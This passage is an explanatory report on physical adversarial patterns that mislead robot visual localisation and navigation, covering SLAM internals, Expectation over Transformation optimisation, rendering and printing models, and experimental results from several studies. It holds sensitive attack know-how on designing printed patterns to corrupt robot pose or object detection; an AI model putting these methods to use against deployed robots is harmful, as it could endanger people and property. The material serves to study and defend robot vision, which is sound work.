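# Physical adversarial patterns that mislead robot localisation from many viewpoints

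## How robots find their position from images, and what an attacker can change

Visual localisation is the estimation of a robot's position and orientation from camera images. Delivery robots, warehouse carts, drones and some robot vacuum cleaners depend on it, partly because cameras are cheap and partly because satellite positioning works badly indoors, where walls absorb or reflect the signal. A physical adversarial pattern is a printed or projected design placed in a robot's surroundings to make its software misjudge the position of the robot or of things around it. Research on these patterns combines robot navigation with the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs built to cause errors in machine learning systems. It differs from older work on fooling image classifiers because the robot moves, so it views the pattern from a series of positions and its software compares the views.

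A robot is carrying parcels down an office corridor to a door, using a forward-facing camera and a map of the floor from an earlier trip. Its *pose* is its position and orientation in three dimensions. Describing the pose takes six numbers, but on a level floor only three of them change much: distance along the corridor, distance from the walls, and heading.

### From a camera frame to a pose

*ORB-SLAM* (Mur-Artal, Montiel and Tardós, 2015) described a complete system for getting those numbers from a single camera, and its descendant ORB-SLAM3 is still the usual reference design. The software searches each frame for corners, small spots where the brightness changes sharply in more than one direction, such as the edge of a door sign or a screw in a bracket. It keeps about 1,000 of them in a modest-sized image. To spread them out, it divides the image into a grid, and it adjusts how many corners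 it keeps per cell when some cells show only blank wall. It then computes a descriptor for each corner, a string of 256 bits encoding what the spot looks like.

The software then matches corners in the new image to known 3D points on the map. It predicts the robot's new pose by assuming that its speed has not changed, works out where each point should appear in the image, and looks near that spot for a corner with a similar descriptor. In *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*, Xu, Deng and colleagues describe a further filter in systems of this family. The software groups the matches into 30-degree bins by how far each feature appears to have rotated, and keeps only those in the three fullest bins.

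The estimated pose is then the one that makes the map points land closest to the corners matched with them:

$$\hat{T}=\arg\min_{T}\sum_i \rho\left(\lVert x_i-\pi(T X_i)\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $X_i$ is the 3D position of map point $i$, $x_i$ is the pixel where the camera saw it, $\pi$ is the projection through the lens onto the sensor, and $T$ is the pose, which the software adjusts to minimise the sum. The function $\rho$ limits the influence of matches that disagree badly with the rest, so a few wrong matches do little harm. But the sum does not distinguish points on the building from points on a poster put up yesterday, and if most of the matches err in the same direction, the estimated pose shifts to fit them. Xu and colleagues therefore conclude that an attacker has to alter a majority of the features in the optimisation to shift the pose by much.

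Corridors are difficult for visual localisation because plain walls and shiny floors yield few corners to track, and some of those corners are on things that move. *Line-Augmented cuVSLAM* (Molloy, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for a system that runs on small onboard computers. It adds straight edges as a second kind of landmark, which cut the mean trajectory error by 38.5% over 22 recorded indoor sequences. The paper's derivation also shows that a line's projection does not change when the camera moves parallel to it. Skirting boards and ceiling edges run parallel to the corridor, so however many of them the parcel robot tracks, it cannot use them to measure how far along the corridor it has moved. For that it needs door frames, signs, notices and other features on the walls, many of which a visitor could change.

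Some systems don't rely on corners: direct methods compare raw pixel brightness between frames, and newer systems use a neural network for matching. In *Why does Deep Learning Improve Visual SLAM?*, Cioffi and Scaramuzza (2026) replaced only the matching step of ORB-SLAM3, using a network that predicts how pixels move from one image to another. They also used the network's confidence to weight each match in the optimisation. With those two changes, the classical system rivalled the leading learned ones on simulated data and beat them on drone recordings. So a strong current design can use a neural network to match pixels and ordinary geometry for the steps that follow. The heavier learned systems need more computing power than many mobile robots carry, according to *Online Adaptation of Visual Odometry Frontends with Image-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is a reason to expect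 robots to use both classical and learned designs for some time.

### From single poses to a map and a route

*Visual odometry* is the simplest use of such estimates. The software works out the camera's motion between each image and the next and chains the steps together:

$$T_n = T_0\,\Delta_1\,\Delta_2\cdots\Delta_n$$

An error in one pose estimate carries over into every later one. If the parcel robot's heading estimate is wrong by one degree at the start of a straight 20-metre run, its position estimate will be about 35 centimetres off to the side by the end, even if each later step is perfect.

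*Visual SLAM* (simultaneous localisation and mapping) builds a map from the images while estimating the robot's pose within it, so the software can use the map to correct its estimates. ORB-SLAM runs three modules in parallel. The tracking module carries out the per-frame procedure described above, which took a median of 31 milliseconds on a laptop processor. It also saves a frame as a *keyframe* when it differs enough from the last one saved. If too few matches survive, the software has lost track of the robot and must search the whole map for it, which is called relocalisation.

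Local mapping processes only keyframes. It triangulates new map points from pairs of keyframes, then runs bundle adjustment, which solves for the nearby poses and points together. Tracking holds the points fixed and adjusts only the current pose. Local mapping deletes a new point unless tracking finds it in more than a quarter of the frames where it should be visible and at least three keyframes contain it. A small pose error in one frame may therefore disappear a moment later. But local mapping can also add a bad point to the map, where it will affect frames that never contained whatever caused the error.

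The third module handles *loop closure*, which means recognising a place seen before and correcting the map and trajectory to agree with it. With one camera, the map can drift in seven ways: three of position, three of rotation, and one of scale. The module computes the transformation that aligns the two visits, merges duplicate points, and spreads the accumulated error back along the route. This changes more of the map at once than any other step. In a 2.2-kilometre recording from a campus robot, Mur-Artal and colleagues timed these corrections at half a second when the map held 287 keyframes and 4.7 seconds when it held 4,496.

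To close a loop, the software must first recognise a place the robot has visited before. *Visual place recognition* does this by finding the stored image that best matches the current view. In the usual procedure, described in *Visual Place Recognition* (Schubert, Neubert and colleagues, 2023), the software condenses each image into one long vector, compares it with the stored vectors, and accepts either the best match or every match above a threshold. A well-known problem is perceptual aliasing, where two separate places look nearly the same. *Going Places* (Milford and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of software matching a corridor in one building to a similar corridor in another, after which the optimiser may distort the entire map to make the two coincide.

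Systems therefore check a match before acting on it. ORB-SLAM waits for three consistent candidates in a row, then tests whether enough points fit a single transformation. The more recent *UniLoop* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retrieves candidates, scores whether each one shows the same place as the query image, and estimates the relative pose only for pairs that pass. On one street-level benchmark, its top-ranked image was correct for 90.1% of queries, so the check is needed even when there is no attacker.

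A single image does not contain depth, and one moving camera recovers the shape of a scene but not its size in metres. Two cameras a fixed distance apart solve both problems. A door handle, for example, appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the left and right images, and the shift between them, called the *disparity*, shrinks as distance grows. Software that matches points across the two images can therefore calculate distance from a pair taken at the same moment, but a wrong match produces a wrong distance.

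The pose then goes to the planner. *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers* (Macenski, Moore and colleagues, 2023) describes how planning works in Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package. A global planner finds a route, and a local planner follows it while allowing for how the robot can move. Both read a cost map, a grid of cells usually five centimetres across. Some obstacles in the grid come from the stored map, and others come from live sensor data. To add the live ones, the software draws a ray from the sensor's estimated pose to each measured point and marks the end of the ray as occupied. The final output is a velocity command for the wheels, as the software diagram in *GenNav* (2020) shows for a generic indoor robot. Nav2's default planner tends to send robots down the middle of hallways. With the 35-centimetre error from the odometry example, the middle according to the map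 is seven cells from the actual middle.

### Noise in a file, patterns in a room

Kurakin and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, define an adversarial example as an input modified very slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Earlier work had assumed an attacker who could feed data straight into the model, but they studied images that first pass through a camera. The method in *Adversarial Patch* (2017) makes a plainly visible change instead of a subtle one, and confines it to one region that an attacker can print and place in any scene. In this report, an *adversarial patch* is a bounded pattern placed in the scene and designed to make a robot's vision system err. The vision system need not be a classifier, and some systems, such as corner detectors, can work without machine learning.

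The difference between the two situations is easiest to see in symbols. Wang, Hu and Mu (2025), in *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, a survey of attacks on navigating agents, write the disturbed image as the original plus a perturbation:

$$I'_t = I_t + \delta_t$$

An attacker inside the software can pick a new $\delta_t$ for each frame and touch any pixel. For a pattern in the room, the notation of Chen, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation*, fits better:

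$$I'_t = R(S, P;\, L, v_t)$$

where $S$ is the scene, $P$ the patch, $L$ the lighting, $v_t$ the viewpoint at time $t$, and $R$ everything that happens between the scene and the image file. For a print, the attacker chooses $P$ once. The robot's own driving determines $v_t$, and the building determines most of $S$ and $L$.

The attacker therefore faces several restrictions, and *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) lists the main ones. The pattern must work at different distances and angles, and the attacker cannot control the background. The changes must be strong enough for the camera to register, and the colours must be ones a printer can reproduce. *AdvScene* (2026) adds lighting and sensor noise to the list. The standard remedy is to optimise the pattern over many simulated views at once.

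Attacks on localisation face a restriction that attacks on classifiers do not, because a stationary poster moves through the robot's images exactly as a fixed object should. A corner-based system can use the poster as a good landmark, and in a bare corridor it would probably improve the position estimate. An eye-catching pattern is therefore not enough. It must cause wrong matches, mislead a learned network about motion, make one place resemble another, or actually move, as projected light can.

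### Which estimate is wrong, and how good the evidence is

*Self-localisation error* is the difference between the robot's estimated pose and its true pose. *Object localisation error* is an error in the robot's estimate of where an obstacle or goal is, or a failure to detect it. The two can occur separately. For example, Chen and colleagues designed their patches to hide a target object, such as a television or a chair, from the detector of a robot that is looking for it. The robot may fail to find the object even when it estimates its own pose accurately.

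Suppose the parcel robot's estimated position is 35 centimetres too far left, with the heading correct. A box that it detects ahead will also appear 35 centimetres too far left on the map, because the software draws its rays from the estimated pose, so the distance between robot and box is still correct. But stored obstacles, such as walls, glass doors and the edge of a stairwell that the sensors don't pick up, will be in the wrong place relative to the robot. A patch that hides the box leaves the pose correct but makes the way ahead appear clear.

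A second distinction is between *physically realisable* and *physically demonstrated* attacks. An attack is realisable if someone could make it and place it in the world without access to the robot's software. It is demonstrated only if someone has built it and tested it in front of a real camera or robot. Paper titles tend to use "realisable", which readers can easily take to mean "demonstrated". Chen and colleagues ran the navigation experiments behind their headline figures in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, so those experiments support only the claim that the attack is realisable. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) usefully gives physical demonstration its own column in its tables.

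Researchers can also edit a pattern into recorded images, a test that falls between a simulator and a real corridor. This keeps real lighting and camera noise in the rest of the picture but skips the printing, and the recorded robot follows the same route whatever position its software estimates. Errors change what the robot sees next only in a *closed loop*, where it acts on its estimates. Xu and colleagues began with a test even further from the physical world, shifting the extracted features directly in recorded driving data with no object in the scene. They used this to check their reasoning and called it impractical as an attack, then moved on to a physical robot.

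### Three meanings of "multi-view"

A *multi-view attack* uses a single pattern that must work from a set of camera positions, either over time or in several cameras at once. The term is used in papers for situations with quite different requirements.

The most common source of multiple viewpoints is a single moving camera. As the parcel robot approaches a notice on the wall, the notice grows from a few pixels to a large part of the frame and its slant changes. The pattern has to keep working throughout the approach, or at least for long enough to mislead the robot. In their survey, Wang and colleagues use "multi-view patch" to mean roughly this kind of pattern, one optimised to work from many angles. Success in most frames may be enough against a detector that processes each image separately, but SLAM compares frames with one another, so the errors also have to be consistent across frames.

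Other robots carry several cameras. The system that Molloy and colleagues extended supports up to 32. A camera facing backwards may never see the pattern, and its matches then bring the estimated pose closer to the true one. To control the estimate, an attacker would have to affect enough of the cameras at the same time, and the robot's design determines which directions they face.

Unlike an attack on other multi-camera setups, an attack on a stereo pair targets the small shift between two almost identical views. A pattern could look the same to both cameras and still cause errors if it leads the software to match a spot in the left image with the wrong spot in the right.

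### What the attacker knows, can reach and wants

Attackers differ first in what they know about the software. A *white-box* attacker knows the model fully and can calculate how each change to the pattern affects the output. Chen and colleagues optimised their patches in this setting. A *grey-box* attacker knows only which kind of system the robot uses, and a *black-box* attacker sees at most the system's outputs. The difference between white-box and grey-box is small for robots running open-source software, since anyone who learns that a robot uses ORB-SLAM3 can download the code. The settings, camera calibration and stored map remain hidden.

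For localisation, an attacker's knowledge of the place may matter more than knowledge of the software. In Xu and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has only grey-box knowledge of the software but knows the victim's general route, and travels it beforehand with a similar camera to collect images. That seems a fair assumption for a delivery robot that covers the same public corridor many times a day, but much less fair for a robot exploring a building for the first time.

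The attacks considered here leave the robot's software and hardware alone. According to Chen and colleagues, the attacker can alter the victim's environment but not its model, and typically has no control over its camera. The attacker is therefore limited to stickers, objects and projected light, and cannot tamper with training data or use the malicious instructions to language models that Wang and colleagues classify as model-based attacks. Most attackers will also want to go unnoticed by people. In a corridor, the pattern only needs to resemble something that might reasonably hang there.

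The attacker's easiest aim is to make the parcel robot's position estimate wrong in any direction. Causing a chosen error is harder, for example making the robot place itself one door further along so that it delivers to the wrong office. The pattern then has to shift the estimate in a particular direction and by a particular amount, even though later optimisation tends to reverse the shift. Xu and colleagues therefore look for long gaps between keyframes, when tracking continues without correction from local mapping.

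An attacker can make a robot lose tracking by leaving it with too few good matches, without having to induce a particular wrong position. The robot then slows, turns or stops while it tries to relocalise. This is a nuisance for a parcel robot in an empty corridor, but for a vehicle with traffic behind it or a drone in the air, it could be the most dangerous of the three.

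## Making one pattern work from many viewpoints

A notice on a corridor wall looks different in every frame a passing robot records. If the parcel robot's camera spreads an 80-degree field of view over 640 pixels, a notice half a metre wide covers about 95 pixels from two metres away but only about 19 from ten metres, where its finer detail disappears. The notice looks half as wide from 60 degrees off the perpendicular as from straight ahead, and about a third as wide from 70 degrees. Lamps and shadows change its colours, and people walking past cover parts of it.

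A pattern tuned to a single image usually fails from other viewpoints. The optimiser adjusts each pixel of the pattern so that many small effects inside the network add up to a wrong answer, and those effects depend on which colour lands on which pixel of the camera image. When the pattern appears smaller or slanted, its colours land on different pixels and the effects largely stop adding up.

Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, measured how rotation affects adversarial patches. They pasted patches digitally into photographs at a range of angles and recorded how often an image classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen. Patches designed only for an upright view worked almost every time when upright, at least for the easier target labels, but failed as soon as they were rotated in the image. Averaged over all angles, their success rate on the five easiest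 labels was 8%. Designing patches for every rotation raised it to 81% but lowered the peak success rate. For labels of middling difficulty, the all-rotation patches worked 40% to 80% of the time at any angle, while the upright-only patches came close to 100% when upright.

Turning the patch away from the camera was harder to compensate for. Success dropped steeply at about 60 degrees and reached zero by 70 in almost every case, however wide a range of angles the designers included. A robot driving down the middle of a two-metre-wide corridor comes within 60 degrees of a wall notice's perpendicular only in the last 1.7 metres before it draws level with the notice. A forward-facing camera with an 80-degree view loses sight of the notice 1.2 metres before the robot draws level. This would leave the pattern about half a metre of the robot's travel in which to work, or half a second at one metre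 per second. A network that estimates motion may not have the same cutoff as a classifier, but it receives the same foreshortened image.

### Averaging over viewpoints

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard remedy of optimising over many simulated views and named it Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Their paper appeared at a conference in 2018. In the notation used earlier for a pattern in a room, the attacker looks for

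$$P^*=\arg\max_P\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim V,\;L\sim\Lambda}\left[\ell\big(f(R(S,P;L,v)),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the robot's vision model, $y$ is the correct output, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the model's output gets worse. $V$ and $\Lambda$ are the ranges of viewpoints and lighting that the attacker expects, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them.

Nobody can compute that average exactly, because a corridor offers endlessly many viewpoints, so the optimiser estimates it from samples. It draws a handful of camera positions and lighting conditions, renders the current pattern into the scene for each one, and runs the vision model on the resulting images. Then it works backwards through the model and the renderer to find how a small change to each colour value in the pattern would change the loss. These gradients often conflict, since darkening a spot may help the attack from the left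 and hurt it from the right. The optimiser averages them and moves every value a small step in the direction that helps on balance:

$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_P\,\ell\big(f(R(S,P;L_i,v_i)),y_i\big),\qquad P\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(P+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\,0,\,1\big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and clipping keeps each colour value between 0 and 1. The loop then repeats with newly sampled views.

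*Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* (Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of this loop in which the loss measures drift over a whole trajectory. The algorithm in its supplement starts from random noise and sums the gradients over all the training trajectories before each update to the patch. It also scores every intermediate patch on an evaluation set, which can consist of other trajectories, and keeps the best patch instead of the last. This reduces the risk of ending up with a pattern that works only from the views used to make it.

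Athalye and colleagues tested their method in simulation and on real objects. They wanted the objects to look nearly normal, so they subtracted a penalty for visible colour change from the objective. A designer of conspicuous patches can leave this penalty out. In simulation, an image classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 83.4% of random views, averaged over 200 textures for ten object shapes. The researchers then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, and walked around them taking 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59. These results showed that one fixed surface can mislead a network from many directions, although the classifier judged each photograph separately and no robot was involved.

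The method isn't guaranteed to work outside the range of views the attacker chose. For the turtle, that range included every rotation and a fourfold variation in brightness, but the camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. A robot that first detects a notice at ten metres and passes it at one metre views it over a tenfold range of distances. Athalye and colleagues also found that a larger set of transformations generally needs a larger change to the surface.

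Averages can also hide weak spots. A pattern that works in 90% of views might fail in scattered frames or along one continuous stretch of the approach, and the objective gives both the same score. For localisation, the continuous stretch is much worse for the attacker because the software gets a run of clean frames to recover. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in painted camouflage that hides cars from detectors. Its optimiser searches for the combinations of angle, distance and lighting where the camouflage does worst, and concentrates on those. With this change and a more realistic renderer, the detectors' average precision fell about six percentage points further than under the best competing camouflage, in both digital and physical tests.

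Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion*, weight the views by importance instead. They attack an agent that follows spoken-style instructions such as "go to the chair". They alter the surface of an object, such as the chair, so that the agent's vision model mislabels it from many sides. The agent then stores the object under the wrong label in its map and looks for the chair elsewhere.

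### From the pattern to the pixels

The loop depends on the rendering step $R$, which has to predict what the camera will record and also supply gradients. For a flat print there is a cheap way to do this. Any two views of a plane are related by a *homography*, a 3×3 matrix that moves each point of one image to its place in the other. If the camera rotates by $\mathbf{R}$ and the scene shifts by $\mathbf{t}$ relative to it, and the plane has normal $\mathbf{n}$ and lies at distance $d$ from the first camera position, the matrix is

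$$\mathbf{H}=\mathbf{K}\left(\mathbf{R}+\frac{\mathbf{t}\,\mathbf{n}^{\top}}{d}\right)\mathbf{K}^{-1}$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ holds the camera's focal length and image centre. Since $\mathbf{t}$ appears divided by $d$, a step of ten centimetres distorts a nearby poster far more than a distant one. An attacker doesn't need to know any of these quantities separately. The matrix has eight free numbers, and the positions of the poster's four corners in the image are enough to fix them.

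A homography places the pattern but leaves out the light. Nemcovsky and colleagues add it with two reference images for every frame. In $I_0$ the patch area appears as it would if the print were entirely black, and in $I_1$ as it would if the print were entirely white. Each pixel of the final image lies somewhere between the two:

$$I_P=H(P)\cdot(I_1-I_0)+I_0$$

Suppose one pixel records black paper as 0.1 and white paper as 0.7. It then records a mid-grey spot with value 0.5 as 0.4. In a dim corner, black and white might record as 0.05 and 0.15, which squeezes the whole pattern into a tenth of the camera's range. By the formula, a change in the pattern alters the image in proportion to $I_1-I_0$, so deep shadow and glare that washes out the image both weaken the pattern, whatever its design.

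For their synthetic scenes, Nemcovsky and colleagues used Blender, a 3D modelling program, to produce both reference images and to compute where other objects blocked the view of the patch. For real footage, they flew a small drone in an indoor arena and marked the patch area with printed black and white squares. The squares provided the corner positions and samples of how black and white ink looked in that light. The researchers estimated the black and white limits from the pixels in the patch area, allowed for uneven lighting across it, and edited the pattern into the recorded frames.

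Curved surfaces need a fuller model, because parts of a bottle hide other parts and each part catches the light differently. *Differentiable rendering* draws a 3D scene in a way that lets software trace how each texture value affects each pixel. Ordinary graphics programs don't provide this. Athalye and colleagues modified a renderer so that it reported, for every pixel, which points of the texture landed there. With the pose and lighting fixed, the image is then

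$$I=\mathbf{M}x+\mathbf{b}$$

where $x$ is the texture, $\mathbf{M}$ spreads it over the pixels and $\mathbf{b}$ is the background. The flat-patch formula is a special case, in which $\mathbf{M}$ applies the homography and then scales by $I_1-I_0$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is $I_0$. The practical difference is in how $\mathbf{M}$ comes about. A homography needs four corners in a photograph, whereas a renderer needs a 3D model of the object and recomputes $\mathbf{M}$ for every new pose.

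Rendering a full scene this way takes a lot of computation, so attackers often split the work. In *Beyond the Patch*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) render the room with a standard robot simulator and only the adversarial object with a differentiable renderer, then paste the second image over the first. Lou and colleagues rebuild real objects from photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a large set of soft, coloured blobs. This method renders quickly, supplies gradients and avoids the coarse vehicles and streets of a driving simulator.

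### A patch that hides the goal

The goal-hiding patches of Chen and colleagues are a complete attack built on these principles. The simulated agent starts at a random spot in a digital copy of a home and recognises objects with Mask R-CNN, a network that outlines and labels what it finds in an image. The patch goes on the goal object. Li and Jiang (2026), in *AdvNav*, attack similar agents by altering the camera images directly, which is impossible with a printed pattern.

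To choose training views, Chen and colleagues place virtual cameras in rings around the object. With $N$ cameras to a ring of radius $r$ and the object's centre at $(c_x,c_y,c_z)$, camera $i$ sits at

$$\mathbf{p}_i(r)=\left(c_x+r\cos\frac{2\pi i}{N},\;c_y,\;c_z+r\sin\frac{2\pi i}{N}\right)$$

and points inwards. They discard every view in which the detector misses the object anyway, since a patch can't hide what the network has already overlooked. All the cameras share the height $c_y$, so the sampling covers direction and distance but never looks down on the object or up at it.

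The patch is 512 by 512 pixels, each with three colour values and an opacity. The optimiser runs for 100 iterations on a loss that combines four of the detector's internal errors, weighting the object's class error at 0.7 and the others at 0.1 each. It first improves the colours while holding the opacity constant, then does the reverse. Chen and colleagues separate the two steps because adjusting both together from the start could pair strong colours with a poorly chosen opacity and leave a garish patch.

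One experiment tested detection on a television, with 20 views for training and 100 new ones for scoring. The detector missed the bare television in 19% of views. A patch trained on a single view raised that to 74%, and training on twenty views raised it to 89%. Optimising the opacity brought it to 98%. A random texture reached only 30%, so covering part of the screen explains little of the effect. The single-view result is surprisingly high, given how badly single-view patches do in other studies. A television is flat and people look at it from one side, so one view may resemble most of the others.

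A score out of 100 views should be a whole percentage, but the exact figures, such as 19.01% and 98.35%, all match counts out of 121. The test set may therefore have included the training views, which would inflate the scores of the patches trained on twenty of them.

The second stage used the same detection loss as the first, with no term that rewards a fainter patch, so it gave the attack more values to adjust. It didn't sacrifice effectiveness to make the patch less noticeable, even though its purpose suggests it would. In a separate test with uniform opacity, a nearly invisible patch at 20% made the detector fail in 22% of views, barely more than with no patch. At 60% opacity, the detector failed in 91% of views.

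In the navigation tests, the average success rate fell from 94.85% to 72.46%, with large differences between objects. Path efficiency in the table is a standard score that gives full credit only for reaching the goal by the shortest route.

| Goal object | Success without patch | Success with patch | Path efficiency, without → with | Final distance from goal, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
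| Television | 100% | 60% | 63.03 → 14.81 | 0.04 m → 1.68 m |
| Plant | 93.75% | 62.5% | 26.60 → 7.98 | 0.24 m → 0.73 m |
| Bed | 94.11% | 94.11% | 55.83 → 46.44 | 0.16 m → 0.16 m |
| Chair | 100% | 83.33% | 65.18 → 47.12 | 0.22 m → 0.34 m |
| Sofa | 100% | 78.57% | 57.28 → 42.19 | 0.36 m → 0.52 m |
| Toilet | 81.25% | 56.25% | 43.32 → 27.42 | 1.32 m → 1.93 m |
| Average | 94.85% | 72.46% | 51.87 → 30.99 | 0.39 m → 0.89 m |

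The agent found the bed just as often with the patch as without, but took a less direct route. This is probably because a bed is large enough for the detector to recognise from the parts the patch doesn't cover, though Chen and colleagues did not test this. The percentages again don't fit the stated 100 episodes per object. The smallest episode counts that match are 16 for plants and toilets and 17 for beds. With those counts, successes for plants would have dropped from 15 to 10.

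In the television tests, the detector failed in 98% of views, yet the agent still reached the television in 60% of runs. A moving agent gets many looks at its goal. If each look had an independent 1.65% chance of detecting the television, 50 looks would give a 56% chance of at least one detection. Real looks are not independent, and one detection may not be enough, but the calculation suggests that a patch must fail very rarely to defeat a robot that keeps searching.

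Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did no physical experiment, and their patch leaves the agent's estimate of its own pose untouched.

### Solid objects and a moving arm

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence from a real robot among these studies, though their robot was reaching for objects, not navigating. A camera on the wrist of a robot arm feeds a network that turns each image directly into a movement. The network is meant to guide the gripper to a goal object, such as a soup can, while a second object with an adversarial texture is meant to draw it away. The system does not estimate pose, but the wrist camera swings around and closes in on the objects, so the texture has to keep working through much the same changes of view as a notice in front of a moving robot would.

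The study compared a textured solid object with a flat patch under equal conditions in simulation. The flat patch was the top face of a thin slab, optimised with the same procedure. From nearly overhead, the solid object lured the arm in 78% of runs and the slab in 73%. At viewing angles of 60 to 70 degrees, both were less effective, but the solid object's rate fell to 40% and the slab's to 15%. Much of the solid object's advantage comes from its apparent size, because a bottle seen from the side fills far more of the image than a flat sheet does.

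From far away, a camera captures only the broad shapes in a texture, while fine detail matters close up, and optimising for all distances together mixes the two. Lee and colleagues therefore start with distant views and move gradually to near ones over five stages, so that the optimiser forms the broad shapes first and adds detail later. With this order, the object lured the arm in 80% of simulated runs, compared with 74% when the optimiser sampled all distances evenly and 67% when it started with near views. In the reversed order, the later stages blurred the detail created earlier.

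Once an attack works, the robot moves differently and sees the object from different places, so the views needed to train the pattern depend on the pattern itself. Sampling from a fixed ring of cameras doesn't account for this. Lee and colleagues address it by running the robot for ten steps at a time with the current texture and training on the images it collects.

The aim of the attack also affects whether the pattern stays in view. A texture optimised only to make the arm's movements wrong caused it to miss its goal in just 15% of runs, because the arm soon turned away, lost sight of the object and recovered. A texture that pulled the arm towards itself stayed in view, and the arm missed its goal in 82% of runs. A poster that disturbs a navigating robot's position estimate does not keep itself in view in this way, unless the error happens to steer the robot towards it.

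The physical test used a cube and a cylinder with printed textures, placed in front of a Fetch mobile robot with a wrist camera. Each object was tested 30 times in each of two scenes.

| Scene and object | Lured the arm, simulation | Lured the arm, real robot | Missed the goal, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scene, cube | 71.6% | 60% | 73.3% |
| First scene, cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
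| Second scene, cube | 72.8% | 50% | 60% |
| Second scene, cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

This is a physical demonstration in a closed loop. With 30 trials, a rate of 50% is uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the objects is unreliable, but the overall effect is clear. The effect weakened under harder conditions. The object lured the arm in 43% of trials in the first scene and 37% in the second when 40% to 70% of it was hidden from the camera, and in 37% and 33% under changing light from a monitor.

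The texture also worked on networks that Lee and colleagues had not used to design it. In simulation, it lured the arm in 79% of runs with the original network and in 57% to 71% with three others. However, they had trained all four networks for the same task, and an attacker facing an unknown localisation system would probably have less information.

### Errors from printing, light and rendering

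A printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and the camera alters the colours further. Athalye and colleagues found large colour errors that varied from print to print, even in commercial 3D printing. They treated these errors as another random transformation, scaling each colour channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 during optimisation. The resulting texture works with an unknown printer, but it has to be stronger than one made for a known printer.

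More recent work measures the distortion instead. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on robots that follow written instructions, trains a small neural network to predict how digital colours will look after printing and photographing. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) fits a cubic polynomial to a printed colour chart. Both still use EOT for the remaining variation. The second method photographs the chart with the robot's own camera, which is simple in a laboratory, but an attacker who can only hang things in a corridor would have to calibrate with a similar camera and accept some error.

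Chen and colleagues suggest printing their transparent patches on clear film with a laser printer. But ordinary laser printers have no white toner, so the film could only darken the surface behind it, whereas a simulated patch with adjustable opacity can also lighten it.

Each renderer also has quirks that an optimiser can exploit or a test can fail to reveal. Chen and colleagues optimised their patch in Mitsuba 3, which simulates how light travels, then rendered it in Blender and Habitat. The patch looked different in all three. Habitat doesn't support transparent materials, so the patch stood out more there than intended. They ran the navigation tests in Habitat, so the reported drop in success came from this more conspicuous version.

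Lou and colleagues found that the optimiser in their earlier work gave the camouflage one texture from the left and another from the right, which paint cannot reproduce. This was possible because standard Gaussian splatting lets each blob's colour vary with the viewing direction, to imitate highlights and reflections. Their newer version stores the surface colour separately from the lighting, so the texture has to be the same from every side.

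Tests that paste the pattern into photographs can also mislead, as *AdvScene* shows by comparing them with matched physical captures in seven real scenes. It rebuilds each scene from photographs, attaches the patch to a surface in the reconstruction, and renders it from new positions. Attack success in these renderings agreed with the physical captures 99.3% of the time, against 93.5% for patches that were simply warped and pasted. The pasting errors were concentrated in close views from the side, where pasting could predict a high success rate for a printed patch that almost never worked. In wider simulated tests on classifiers and object detectors, patches often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances around the view they were made for. Optimising over realistic changes of viewpoint widened that range, while penalties for unprintable colours and rough texture mainly affected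 how printable or smooth the patch was.

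## Patches that bias learned motion estimates

Patches against visual odometry, unlike the goal-hiding patches, corrupt the robot's estimate of its own pose, and odometry alone has no map to correct the error. The main target in this research is TartanVO, an open-source neural odometry model that Wang, Hu and Scherer introduced in *TartanVO* (2020).

### From two images to one motion

TartanVO takes two consecutive images and processes them in two stages. The first network, PWC-Net, estimates the *optical flow*, a field of arrows showing how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved. The second, a modified version of the image network ResNet50, takes in the whole field and outputs a rotation and a translation:

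$$F_t=f_{\text{flow}}(I_{t-1},I_t),\qquad \hat\Delta_t=(\hat{\mathbf R}_t,\hat{\mathbf q}_t)=f_{\text{pose}}(F_t,K)$$

Here $K$ holds the focal length and image centre, which the network needs because a longer lens makes the same motion look larger. When the parcel robot drives straight ahead, the arrows spread outwards from a point near the middle of the image. When it turns left, the whole picture shifts to the right. The pose network learned to interpret these patterns from hundreds of thousands of simulated frames. It has no explicit step for discarding arrows that disagree with the majority, as ORB-SLAM does with its matches, so flow on a poster can influence the motion estimate even if it disagrees with the flow in the rest of the room.

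A single camera can't measure how far it has moved, so TartanVO learns only the direction of travel, and the distance must come from another source, such as a speed sensor. With the scale corrected afterwards, its position estimates drifted by 5.5% of the distance travelled on KITTI, a set of driving recordings it had never trained on, compared with 12.2% for ORB-SLAM. But TartanVO's rotation drift was about ten times ORB-SLAM's, and rotation errors harm accuracy most over a long route.

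### Why a small bias outgrows larger noise

Multiplying the steps together gives the robot's position after $n$ of them, measured from its starting pose:

$$\mathbf p_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf R_1\mathbf R_2\cdots\mathbf R_{t-1}\,\mathbf q_t$$

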